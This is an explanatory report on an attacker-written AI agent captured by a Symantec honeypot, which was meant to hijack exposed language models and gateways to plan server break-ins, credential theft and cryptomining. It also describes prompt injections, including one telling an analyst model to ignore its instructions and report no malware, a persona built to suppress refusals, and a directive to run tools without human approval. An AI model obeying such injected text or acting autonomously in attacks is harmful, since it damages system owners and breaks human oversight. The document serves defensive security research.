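# The "Skynet mode" AI agent that looks for exposed language models to hijack

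## What was found in October 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

On 21 October 2026 the security company Symantec published an account of instructions that unidentified people had written for an AI agent. The agent's task is to search the internet for language models that strangers can reach, and to use those models, at their owners' expense, to plan attacks on other computers. These attacks involve breaking into servers, copying databases and passwords, and installing software that earns cryptocurrency for the attackers. Symantec has the instructions because the attackers sent them to a honeypot, a decoy system that posed as an unprotected model and recorded what reached it. One part of the instructions is named "Skynet", after the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and many headlines used the name.

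Symantec's researchers think the agent marks a change in how attackers use AI. Its operators (the people who built and ran it) made a model part of the attack tool instead of trying to trick a public chatbot into misbehaving. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a description of the model as "a reasoning engine that plans and drives the attack". The researchers concede that none of the individual techniques is new, but they think the combination matters because someone who can give a model a goal needs less skill to go after many targets. This is a judgement about what such an agent could do, since nobody has confirmed a real victim.

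### Models, agents and miners

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. If a user gives it an error message from a web server and asks what went wrong, it writes a diagnosis. It handles text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, so "the server is down again" is about five tokens. Companies that sell access to models usually charge for both the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model produces. People who run a model on their own machines pay for the processors and electricity instead.

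Programs reach a model through its endpoint, the network address that accepts requests. When a customer types a question into a shop's help page, for example, the shop's software may forward the question to an endpoint and display the answer. A commercial provider needs to know whom to bill, so the software attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the shop's account, to each request. Anyone who copies the key can spend the shop's money. Many organisations also run models on their own servers, and some never set up a key or any other check. A model left unprotected in this way is called an exposed model if strangers can reach its endpoint and use it without permission.

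This case also involves AI gateways and MCP servers. An AI gateway is a server that holds the keys to a company's paid model accounts and passes requests on to them. A company with twenty internal applications that all need a model may use one to avoid giving each application its own key. An MCP server gives models access to tools and data, such as a staff calendar or a customer database, through a shared standard called Model Context Protocol. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) lists both among the agent's targets, along with self-hosted models and hastily deployed test systems. Most of this software accepts requests in the same format, so a single scanner can look for all of it.

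A language model by itself only produces text. It cannot open a file or connect to a server. To make it act, a developer writes a program that gives it tools, which are functions the program can run, such as reading a file, fetching a web page or running a command. The model outputs the name of a tool, the program runs that tool and sends back the result, and the process repeats. A model connected to tools and run in a loop like this is an agent, and one turn of the loop is a step.

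Suppose someone tells an agent to find out why a website is slow. The model first requests the server's log, then checks how full the disk is, although nobody told it to look at the disk. Because the disk is 100% full, the model then requests a list of the largest files. Developers often require a human to approve steps that change something, such as deleting those files, but they can leave this requirement out.

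The loop also explains why a stranger's model is useful to an attacker. The model and the tools can run on different computers, even in different countries, as long as requests and answers can pass between them. An attacker who already has scanning and break-in tools needs the model only to decide what to do with them. Symantec describes this division of work, with the hijacked model doing the planning while the attackers' own modules scan other people's machines, break into them and use them for mining. Because a model typically keeps no memory between requests, the program has to send the instructions and tool descriptions along with its requests. An agent that mistakes a decoy for a real model therefore sends its instructions to whoever runs the decoy.

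The mining needs a cryptominer, software that uses a computer's processing power to earn cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency network pays out coins for certain calculations, which consume electricity, so mining on one's own machine may bring in less than it costs. An attacker who plants a miner on a company's web server collects the coins, while the company gets a slower server and a higher power bill. The miner in this case was XMRig, an open-source program that mines the currency Monero. According to Markovic, a script for installing it reached the decoy a day after the agent's instructions did.

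### LLMjacking and its two routes

LLMjacking is the use of someone else's language model without permission, either through an exposed endpoint or with stolen credentials such as an API key. The word combines "LLM", short for "large language model", with "hijacking". IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, from September 2026, groups it with older security terms such as clickjacking, in which an attacker tricks people into clicking on something disguised.

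An intruder can use an exposed endpoint without stealing a secret, simply by finding its address and sending a request. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* describes the mundane version, in which someone comes across a free model and runs a chatbot at the owner's expense. There were more serious cases before Symantec's. In *LLMjacking evolved*, Clark (2026) described an intruder whom the security company Sysdig observed on 12 June using other people's AI computing to build attack tools that work as agents. The idea of using a stranger's model to run an attack was therefore already known when Symantec's report came out four months later.

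Stolen keys are a different problem from exposed endpoints, because a thief with a valid key can use even a well-protected endpoint. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, published on 3 November 2026, describes criminals who steal API keys and cloud credentials, run their own work on the victims' accounts and set up proxy services with the access. An owner needs to close an exposed endpoint, but after a key theft needs to cancel the key and find out how it leaked. The two problems overlap when a company leaves its AI gateway open, because strangers can then spend money on its paid accounts without ever seeing a key.

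Symantec captured an attempt through an endpoint, in which the operators sent their instructions to a system that looked unprotected. Poireault and Markovic both report that the operators could also route the work through a stolen API key. Such keys were among the secrets the agent had orders to collect, so a successful break-in could have supplied the means for more LLMjacking. Using a stranger's model saves attackers money and leaves no account in their name for investigators to trace or a provider to ban.

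### From the capture to the headlines

Symantec captured the instructions in the summer of 2026. Its researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar published their account on 21 October, and Infosecurity Magazine carried Poireault's article the same day. Help Net Security published Markovic's article on 23 October, and TechRadar published Fadilpašić's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (2026) on 26 October. By the end of the month, versions of the story had appeared in at least French, Russian, Norwegian and Italian.

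The headlines mostly describe hijacking as already under way, when "built to hijack" would have been accurate. Poireault's refers to an agent "hijacking models", and Markovic's to hackers who "hijack exposed AI models". Symantec had a text, and the only "model" it recorded the agent reaching was its own decoy, which carried out none of the instructions. Both articles make this clear further down. The headlines do have some basis, because the operators tried to take over what they believed was a stranger's model, and they probably tried other endpoints too. Still, neither article names an owner whose model the agent used.

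Later versions went further. In the summary line under Fadilpašić's headline, the agent is "recruiting other agents" for a cryptomining operation. Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali*, from 29 October, describes what is in effect a botnet of agents under a lead agent (a botnet is a network of hijacked computers run by one controller). This confuses a model with an agent. A model behind an open endpoint answers incoming requests and has no tools or task of its own. The captured instructions did include tools for controlling a botnet, but that would be the more familiar kind, made up of infected machines rather than AI agents.

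The Russian site SecurityLab's coverage was both careful and lurid. On 23 October it published *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* ("One order, 100 thousand actions"; Antipov, 2026). The full headline describes the agent as let off its leash to infect servers, but the article notes that there is no confirmation of a successful attack on a real target. Four days later the site published *Нейросети начали сбиваться в банды и взламывать все подряд* (Antipov, 2026), whose headline announces that neural networks have begun to form gangs and hack everything in sight without human help. However, humans wrote the instructions, picked the goals and stood to collect the money. TechRadar's word "rogue" may not fit either, since the agent was following orders.

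In Norway, Knudsen (2026) wrote in *«Skynet»-agent kaprer KI-modeller og kan utføre 100.000 steg helt uten mennesker* that the agent was now ravaging the internet. The 100,000 steps in the headline are the maximum set in the instructions, and nobody has counted an agent taking that many.

### Where the name comes from

Sources give three accounts of who came up with the name "Skynet". Markovic writes that the operators used it for a directive in their instructions that told the model to run its tools without asking permission and to keep finding and infecting targets by itself. Knudsen credits Symantec with naming the agent. Le Fil IA's *Un agent IA en « mode Skynet » détourne des modèles de langage* (2026) describes "Skynet mode" as a nickname the trade press gave the agent because it could run for so many steps.

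The trade press is the easiest to rule out as the source of the name. Poireault's article of 21 October links to Symantec's post, whose address contains the word "skynet", so Symantec was using the name before the press reported on the agent. Le Fil IA's article is weak evidence because it is a machine-written summary of a report by another site, The Decoder, and no human read it before it was published.

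The operators are more likely than Symantec to have coined the name "Skynet". Markovic's account is more specific than Knudsen's, because it draws directly on More and Yenkar and ties the name to a particular directive in the captured text. Antipov's article of 23 October, which follows the same post, also treats Skynet as a mode in which the model could run. Knudsen's version is an easy mistake to make, since security companies very often name the malware they find, and it may be half right. The operators seem to have named a mode, and the name then spread to the whole agent, first in the address of Symantec's post and then in the press. "The Skynet agent" is still a convenient name for the whole agent, as long as "Skynet mode" refers only to the directive to carry on without asking a human.

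Even if the operators did choose the name, a film reference is very little evidence of what the software does. Malware authors have used the name before. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malicious program uploaded anonymously in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. Text inside the program indicated that its author called it Skynet. The program collected information about the computer it ran on and set up a connection through the anonymity network Tor, but parts of it looked unfinished, and the researchers were tempted to call it a proof of concept.

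They wrote about it because the program contained a message meant for any AI model that a security analyst might use to examine it. The message told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to give a model new instructions by hiding them in the material it is reading. Check Point tried it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and it failed on both. The 2026 Skynet agent differs from this 2025 program in that it uses a model to plan its attacks.

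Check Point also mentions an even older Skynet, a botnet that dates back to at least 2012 and whose author once took questions from the public on Reddit. Like the 2026 agent, it could mine cryptocurrency, so the two are easy to confuse in a web search. Nothing in these reports connects the three beyond the name.

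## How a decoy server captured the agent's instructions

### How a program can pass for a model

In a study of how to detect AI attackers, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) trace decoy systems, or honeypots, back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll set out bait to track a West German hacker who had got into the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A honeypot does no real work, so nobody has an ordinary reason to contact it, and its owner can treat every visitor as suspect.

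A language model is easy to imitate because the programs that use one only send text to an address and get text back. A decoy can therefore work without a model, as long as it accepts requests in the usual format, returns some model names when a scanner requests a list, and replies with plausible answers. Because many kinds of AI software share this format, one decoy can attract scanners looking for any of them. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes a decoy put online by a researcher writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet. The decoy was "nothing exotic", just an endpoint in this format, and scanners soon found it.

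The security company Cobalt has built a decoy called Honey-AI that poses as an MCP server as well as a language model. It records what visitors read from that server and what they send back as tool results. Cobalt is interested in those results because agents often trust them, so an attacker who can tamper with one may be able to slip new instructions to the model.

### Why one request gave away so much

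The operators revealed their whole plan in one message because a model keeps no memory between requests. In the example of the slow website, the agent's first request contains the task and a description of each tool. The second has to repeat both and add the model's first answer and the server's log. The third repeats all of that and adds the state of the disk. By the tenth step, whoever receives the request can read most of what the agent has done so far.

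Some commercial services store a customer's conversation so that it need not be sent again with each request. An agent that works through strangers' servers cannot rely on this, because an owner may close an endpoint at any moment and the model behind the next one has no record of the conversation. Sending everything with each request lets the agent switch models in the middle of a task, but it also reveals the operators' plan to every server they try. Markovic writes that the operators sent the decoy their entire working prompt, including descriptions of about 74 tools, because they expected a live model to carry it out.

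Honest users can take a similar risk to the Skynet agent's operators, who sent their prompt to a server they did not control. After scanners had found the SANS decoy, someone relabelled it with the names of sought-after models and added it to directories of "free" models for developers. A real coding agent, which helps a programmer write software, then connected to it. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a summary of the researcher's account from 31 August 2026, says the decoy received the session history, output from the user's file system, the folders in use and a list of the tools on the user's machine. The decoy did not trigger any of those tools, but a criminal running the same server could have read all of this and tried to manipulate the session.

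### What the 127,000 requests were

Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of different addresses. Poireault says the count runs from the day Symantec set up the decoy to the day it published its report. The total includes requests from everyone who contacted the decoy, for any reason. It usually appears next to a description of the Skynet agent, but Antipov warns in his article of 27 October that it does not represent the number of attacks by the new agent. The published accounts describe only two requests from the operation, one containing the instructions and another, a day later, containing a script for installing a miner.

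According to Markovic, most of the rest fell into three groups. Many senders were looking for model endpoints, which can be as simple as asking a server which model it offers, if any. Others tried stolen API keys. The third large group probed for configuration files that owners had left readable, which often contain passwords and keys. All this traffic is hostile or at least uninvited, but most of it is the kind that simple scripts produce without AI.

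The number of addresses also fits scanners that check a server briefly and move on. If there were at least ten thousand addresses, each sent about a dozen requests at most on average. Neither the number of addresses nor the number of requests shows how many people were involved, because one person can use many addresses and one address can send a huge number of requests. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the public dashboard of a decoy built to catch AI attackers, lists one address that made 156,368 attempts, more than Symantec's decoy logged from all addresses combined.

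A decoy MCP server that ran from May to July 2026 gives a better idea of how few visitors go on to attack. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* reports that about 1,000 sources reached it. Of these, 596 used the protocol properly and 24, or roughly 2%, exploited the server. Those 24 ran 628 commands, read files 255 times and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Tool use on the decoy rose from 39 calls in May to 877 by mid-July. Intruders later used three stolen credentials on a live account with Amazon's cloud service, in two cases to run language models there. The 2% cannot be assumed to hold for Symantec's decoy, which posed as something else, but it shows that contacts can far outnumber attacks.

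### What the capture proves

Symantec's honeypot executed nothing. The attackers' tools stayed on the operators' side, and the decoy never specified one to use. Antipov reports that it sent back a standard message, which left the agent with no action to take.

Symantec therefore learned what the operators wanted a model to do, but not how a model would have done it. A real model might have refused, agreed but planned badly, or got stuck at the first server that behaved unexpectedly. Symantec could have learned more by answering as a model would and naming tools, but the agent might then have used them on somebody else's server, with Symantec in effect directing the attack.

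The captured request also contained a short history, which Antipov describes in his article of 23 October as three earlier attempts to check a legitimate training platform for weaknesses. None found anything an attacker could use. If the history is genuine, another model probably chose those steps, since the decoy gave only a standard reply. The operators would then already have had a working model, either paid for or hijacked. They may also have picked a training platform to test their tool before using it in earnest.

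Antipov's later article mentions that the history could also have prompted the model to continue the task. Language models tend to continue a conversation's pattern, so a model that is shown a record of itself running three scans without objection may treat a fourth as routine. We can't tell from the request which explanation is right, because the sender writes all of it, including the parts that appear to be the model's own earlier answers, and the model has no memory to compare them with. Both explanations could be true, since operators could reuse a real record to encourage the model. Symantec can't identify a victim from the history under either explanation, because the checks found nothing to exploit.

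A Symantec spokesperson told the technology news site The Register that the company had not confirmed the takeover of any real server, according to Antipov's article of 27 October. That does not rule out real takeovers, because Symantec was watching its own decoy and would not have seen the operators send the same prompt to, for example, a university's forgotten test machine. But after several months of monitoring and much publicity, the case for real victims still rests on what the agent was supposed to do.

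The evidence of intent is strong, because the operators actually sent their instructions to what looked like a stranger's model. This attempt at LLMjacking failed only because the model was fake. The capture gives no basis for estimating how many other endpoints the operators tried or what, if anything, they earned.

The request with the miner script came from a different address, which Markovic describes as "rotated", meaning that the sender was switching between addresses. An address is weak evidence of who sent a request, and here the addresses do not link the two requests either. The timing and the shared focus on mining make a common sender likely but do not prove it.

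### Decoys elsewhere in an attack

Symantec's decoy took the place of the model that plans an attack, while a decoy built by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, took the place of the victim. Palisade adapted Cowrie, an open-source honeypot that imitates a computer accepting remote logins over SSH, a standard way of controlling a distant machine by typing commands. This kind of decoy records what an attacker does but receives no instructions that would reveal whether the attacker is a human, a simple script or an AI agent, so Palisade added two tests to distinguish them.

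One test is a prompt injection hidden in the text the decoy displays to anyone who connects. It tells the reader to run an unusual command. A script cannot understand the message and a human has no reason to obey it, but an agent reads all the text it receives and may comply. The other test measures response time. In Palisade's trials, agents responded in 1.7 seconds on average, while humans took more than ten. Palisade calls a visitor that follows the injected instruction a potential agent, and one that also responds at machine speed a confirmed agent.

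In its first three months in public, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. By December 2025 the dashboard showed 16,629,593 attempts, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report more than 21 million attempts by early 2026, with the same numbers of potential and confirmed agents. There may be fewer than 14 separate agents, since the dashboard traces the 14 attempts to only seven addresses, two of which account for four attempts each.

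Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that autonomous hacking agents existed but were not yet a significant force. They add that the decoy received only a small share of the world's attacks, most of it probably opportunistic scanning of low-value targets, and that it could detect only fully autonomous agents. The count is also most of a year old, a long time in this field. The main test works only on agents that obey the hidden message. Check Point found in 2025 that two OpenAI models ignored a prompt injection hidden in malware, so newer agents may also ignore Palisade's message. The number of potential agents stayed flat while attempts rose by more than four million, which could mean that agents were rare or that the trap had begun to miss them.

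Palisade's decoy would probably have missed the Skynet agent anyway. The captured tools included exploits for web software, which can't work on a machine that only imitates remote logins. An agent can be active on the internet for months without connecting to a particular decoy.

Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy Flowise server and published the results on 19 October 2026, two days before Symantec's report. Flowise is a platform for building AI applications, and a Flowise server may connect a model to a company's databases, passwords and other tools. One attacker stole the decoy's credentials, then tried to turn its AI agent into an interactive assistant for attacks, giving it real-world reconnaissance to work on. "Interactive" suggests that a person would ask questions and decide what to do with the answers, whereas the model in the Skynet agent was supposed to make those decisions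 itself.

Zenity Labs had received a set of attack tools in the same way before Symantec did. In March 2026 someone connected to a model server that Zenity was monitoring and sent it the full toolset of HexStrike AI, an open-source package that lets an agent operate more than 150 security tools. In another of Zenity's cases the sender had a real target, and repeated commands to retry suggested that a person was steering the attempt live. Zenity's sensors blocked that attempt before it finished. These cases make it more plausible that the Skynet prompt was a serious attempt, since other people were already using strangers' models for similar work.

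### What decoys can and cannot measure

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and charitable funders to pay for research on honeypots designed for AI agents. Most knowledge of what AI can do in an attack comes from controlled tests, which cannot show how often criminals use agents or what they use them for. A honeypot can record real attempts. It may also show how closely a human is supervising, because an agent that pauses at important decisions may be waiting for someone to approve them. They also hope that defenders will learn to trick agents into revealing their instructions. Symantec did not need a trick to get the agent's instructions, because its decoy had taken the model's place.

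A fake model shows what the operators asked their agent to do, which may be far more than any model could deliver. It cannot measure the agent's skill because it has no defences to test it. To measure skill, Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest honeypots with defences of varying difficulty, so that researchers can see which ones the agent gets past and how quickly.

According to the paper, honeypots should raise almost no false alarms, because a decoy has no legitimate users. The SANS case shows that this assumption is less safe for a decoy model than for a fake server deep inside a company's network. Once someone had advertised the endpoint as free, a programmer could have connected to it in good faith and appeared in the log as another stranger using a model without its owner's permission. The content of a request is therefore better evidence than its arrival. In Symantec's case, the content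 makes an innocent explanation unlikely.

Experienced attackers may also notice that a decoy does not behave like a real system and leave, so its records can over-represent careless attackers. This bias may be smaller than it sounds, because in a study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional testers who explored a network containing decoys interacted with them, even when the researchers had warned them that decoys were present. An agent can also slow its responses to look human, which would lead researchers to undercount agents.

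Deliberately faked evidence is harder to deal with. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention attackers who fed the web domains of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, which led other defenders to block those companies. Somebody who recognised Symantec's decoy could likewise have sent it an alarming prompt with a film reference as a joke. Nothing in the reports suggests this, and it is less likely because a prankster would have had little reason to send the miner script that followed.

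The largest gap in Symantec's published evidence is that it comes from one decoy. A honeypot records only the attackers who find it, so the log can't show whether the operators sent the same prompt to other endpoints, or to how many. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend pooling data from many honeypots to reveal campaigns that no single defender could see.

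## Which language models strangers can reach, and how many there are

Symantec lists four kinds of target for the Skynet agent: self-hosted model servers, AI gateways, hastily built test systems and MCP servers. Owners leave them open for different reasons, and some don't contain a model that could plan an attack.

### How each kind of system comes to be open

A law firm, for instance, might host its own model to avoid sending its documents to an outside company. Ollama, which is free and easy to install, is the program that internet scans find most often. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, according to *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. An owner may do this to use the model from another office, but strangers can then use it too, because Ollama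 has no built-in password check. Users have been asking for one since October 2023, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), but the developers say owners should put a separate program in front of Ollama to check who is connecting.

Anyone who reaches such a server can run prompts on it for free. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, warn that a stranger may also be able to copy or delete the owner's models and, if the software has certain flaws, run code on the machine.

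A gateway has to accept requests from many applications, so its owner may give it a public address and then forget to require a key or leave a known flaw unrepaired. In July 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys (2026) reported that the number of exposed systems running LiteLLM, a gateway program, had nearly doubled in nine months. Attackers were already exploiting a LiteLLM flaw that requires no login. An attacker who breaks into one gateway may get the keys for every model provider it connects to.

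Test systems are often open as soon as they start running. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that some hosting platforms give each new project a public address without requiring a login, so anyone can reach a demonstration meant for three colleagues. The developer may then move on and leave it running. These systems can be more useful to an intruder than they look. TrendAI (2026), a security company, writes that teams set up AI tools quickly, give them real credentials and model keys, and think more about the model's safety than the server's. Many of the tools are also designed to run code that users submit, so an intruder may get control of the computer as well as the keys.

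An MCP server provides tools and data but usually no model, so the Skynet agent could not use it as a planner, but could use it to search a database or run commands on somebody's machine. The protocol's designers built it mainly for programs on a single computer, where the operating system already keeps outsiders out. They specified internet connections later and left logins optional. Padilla blames this history more than careless developers, because the quickest way to set up an MCP server for the internet produces one without a login.

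Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports that more than a thousand of these servers advertised access to databases, and about 90 had tools whose names indicated that they run commands on the host. One seemed to be a personal laptop that exposed its command line and clipboard. Censys read the tools' descriptions but did not try the tools, so some may not work.

Many open MCP servers contain nothing worth stealing. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random selection of servers without logins and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one server, which its owner had meant for internal use, let anyone search more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

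People also leave open the control panels of personal AI agents, which Symantec's list does not include. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, can manage its owner's email, files and chat accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 8 March that Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company DVULN, had found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels in a cursory search. He warned that a stranger could use a badly configured panel to read the agent's passwords and keys, along with months of private messages. The stranger could also write to the owner's contacts as the owner, or change what the owner sees.

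CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a much larger number, 63,070 live OpenClaw systems on 31 March, down sharply from a peak in February. This figure covers every system that responded to Censys's scanner, and some may have required a login.

### Why one scanner can recognise so many products

Most model software accepts requests in the format OpenAI introduced for its own models. Other developers copied the format so that a program written for OpenAI's models can switch to a different model with little more than a change of address. Hou and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 15 popular AI programs and found 23 functions for generating text or chat that follow this format.

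The same convenience helps an attacker, because a scanner can send a request that works on any compatible product, and a sensible answer shows that it has found one. The agent can then use the model immediately, and its operators don't have to adapt it to each product.

Markovic simplifies slightly in extending this to all four kinds of target, since MCP servers use their own message format. But that format is also standard, and every session begins with the same exchange about what each side supports, so a scanner that knows both formats can recognise all four.

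Attackers may not need to scan the internet themselves, because several companies do so continuously and sell or give away searchable lists of what they find. Security teams use these lists to look for their own forgotten systems, and researchers have used them for many of the published counts.

### How many Ollama servers there are

SentinelLABS and Censys reported in January 2026 that they had found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. According to The Hacker News (2026), a little over 30% were in China. That total covers 293 days of scanning. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, while another 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. At any one time, an attacker would therefore have closer to 23,000 servers to choose from than 175,000.

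Other counts range from about 1,100 to more than 300,000. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covers a single day. Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) repeats an earlier search by the security team Cisco Talos on a similar engine, Shodan. The highest figure is an estimate by the security company Cyera. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reported it in *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

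| Date | Source | What the figure covers | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues | FOFA listings | 155,423 |
| September 2025 | Cisco Talos, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | Shodan listings | 1,139 |
| September 2025 | Censys | One day, including likely decoys | 21,100 |
| September 2025 | Censys | The same day, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| January 2026 | SentinelLABS | All servers seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
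| February 2026 | LeakIX | Exposed servers | 12,269 |
| April 2026 | *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | Shodan listings, same search as Talos | Over 25,000 |
| May 2026 | Cyera, in ThaiCERT | Exposed servers | Over 300,000 |

The two Censys figures show how much decoys (honeypots) can distort a count. More than half of the 21,100 servers were on a single Amazon network, and many of those appeared to run an implausible number of unrelated services. Censys concluded that many were probably decoys and removed the most suspicious, which halved the total. If Censys was right, an agent choosing at random from the full list would have reached a decoy about half the time, so it is not very surprising that the Skynet agent's instructions ended up in one.

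A server can also be reachable but not usable, so a count of exposed servers is a poor guide to how many models an attacker could use. Censys sent two harmless questions to the models on the remaining 10,600 servers, and about 1,500 servers, or roughly one in seven, answered at least one. The usable share could be higher, because some of the others may have had working models that were too slow to answer in time.

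Scanners also differ in coverage. Censys found that more than a quarter of Ollama servers did not use the program's standard network settings, so a scanner that checks only for those settings will miss them. Shodan's coverage seems to have been particularly thin in 2025. Its listings grew about 22-fold, from 1,139 servers when Cisco Talos searched it to about 25,000 in April 2026. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* argues that better indexing can't explain all of this growth, but it probably explains most of it. Censys had already found 21,100 servers in the month of the Talos search, and 25,000 is only about a fifth more than that.

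Growth is easier to judge from repeated counts by the same organisation. Censys found about 183,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools in October 2025, and more than 294,000 by July 2026. Sabin (2026) reported in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that Censys's full report in October put the increase at 63% in nine months. These figures cover much more than language models, and an exposed tool may still require a login.

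These counts also cannot be compared with other researchers' totals. Hou and colleagues had counted 320,102 AI services by April 2025, although they looked for only 15 programs. Their total included web interfaces, programming notebooks and image-generation tools, so comparing it with Censys's 294,000 would misleadingly suggest that exposure had fallen.

### Counting MCP servers

*Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) reports 1,862 exposed MCP servers from an early survey. In December 2025, the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 without any authorization controls, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Censys counted 12,520 on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had only started looking on 24 April, so its scanner was probably still finding servers that were already online. People are unlikely to have put thousands of new ones online in eight days.

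Zhou and colleagues sent the standard opening message to 28,715 possible MCP servers that the search engines had listed. Only 7,973 replied as a live MCP server should. They manually checked 100 of those and found one mistake.

Many MCP servers do not last long. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Some were probably on developers' laptops, and others were temporary copies that automated tests create and then delete. Servers with the most serious flaws lasted longer, with only nine of 41 disappearing in the same three days. Padilla thinks this may be because people rely on them for real work.

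Estimates of how many servers lack protection depend on what the researchers count as protection. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested in depth lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a person log in through an existing account. Some of these servers used fixed keys instead, so not all were open to everyone, though a number of the keys were empty or easy to guess. In Padilla's scan of 21 July, 106 of the 464 servers, or about 23%, offered their tools without any credential. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of the servers they studied did so. Goldberg's team checked 119 servers by hand and could list the tools on all of them, but this does not mean the team could use those tools.

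### What an exposed model is worth to an attacker

Most exposed models are small. In Censys's snapshot from September 2025, about 87% of running models took up less than 10 gigabytes and only about 1% took up more than 50. SentinelLABS found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Most were compressed versions, which need less memory but can give worse answers. A model of this size can write a convincing phishing email, but planning a break-in with about 74 tools and no human help is much harder. Small models also tend to lose track of long tasks. The best freely available models are far more capable but need hardware that few owners of exposed models have.

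Many of the machines are in people's homes, though it is hard to tell how many. SentinelLABS places 56% of the servers on the networks of internet access providers, which include home connections. Under a different grouping, home and telecom networks account for 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. Machines on home and telecom networks were less likely to have a model running when the scanner reached them.

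SentinelLABS warns that attackers could disguise their traffic by sending it through home connections, which websites tend to trust. The Skynet agent would not get this cover just by using a household's model, because the attack traffic would still come from the operators' own tools.

Nearly half of the servers advertised support for tools. SentinelLABS treats this as evidence that owners have connected their models to other software, but a model can support tools without its owner having connected any. Tool support would be useful to the Skynet agent either way, because the agent came with its own tools and required a model that could call them. About 5,000 servers were both highly capable and consistently available, with an average uptime of 87%.

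Another reason self-hosted models attract criminals is that no provider watches for misuse. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits.

A gateway may lead to a frontier model, one of the most capable that companies sell. Such a model would be much better at planning an attack, but it may refuse. Its provider can also notice the abuse and close the account, and the gateway's owner may notice when the bill arrives. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers to power offensive tools. One was the operator in the HexStrike case, and another ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a persona designed to suppress refusals.

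The Skynet agent needed only one capable model at a time, so a single open gateway to a frontier model could be more useful to its operators than thousands of small models on home computers.

### Two mining campaigns against AI systems

On 12 June 2026, the security company Darktrace noticed that a customer's AI gateway was contacting a mining pool, a service through which many computers mine cryptocurrency together. *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (Arribas Lopez, 2026) describes the case. The gateway ran on a rented Amazon server and appeared to use LiteLLM to pass requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models. Anyone on the internet could try to log in to the server remotely. Before the mining began, Darktrace saw many short connection attempts, most from one address, which suggests that somebody was guessing passwords.

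The server then downloaded a file that appeared to contain XMRig, the mining program in Symantec's case, and contacted the mining pool a few minutes later. Darktrace alerted the customer, and the server later went offline. How the intruder got in remains unconfirmed. Darktrace had no logs from inside the server and could not see whether any login attempt had succeeded. It found no evidence that the intruder had used a known flaw in LiteLLM.

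The next day, somebody made unusual use of another of the customer's accounts from an address that appeared to be in Vietnam. They tried and failed to list and run models on Bedrock, and also tried to create a new user. This may have been the same intruder returning for the models, but Darktrace did not have enough evidence to connect the two events. Its evidence shows that somebody probably took over a gateway and used its processor for mining. It did not observe anyone using the gateway's models to plan an attack. Mining was a poor choice if the intruder wanted those models, because it drew attention to the server.

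TrendAI's case is better documented because the targets were its own decoys. Between May 2025 and July 2026, it ran these honeypots with Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. They recorded 1,180 attempts to exploit a feature that handles code from users. About half carried the same distinctive configuration data and came from only three addresses. TrendAI traced them to a previously unknown mining operation, which it named LF3.

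The operation took over decoys three times, in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and two of these break-ins were on the same decoy. The intruders installed XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner, and set their software to restart if it stopped. In January they failed to gain full control of the machine but could mine without it. A person seems to have been typing commands that day, and shut down programs that rival intruders had left behind.

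As with the gateway, the intruders wanted a computer and showed no interest in using a model as a planner, whereas the Skynet agent's instructions combine both aims.

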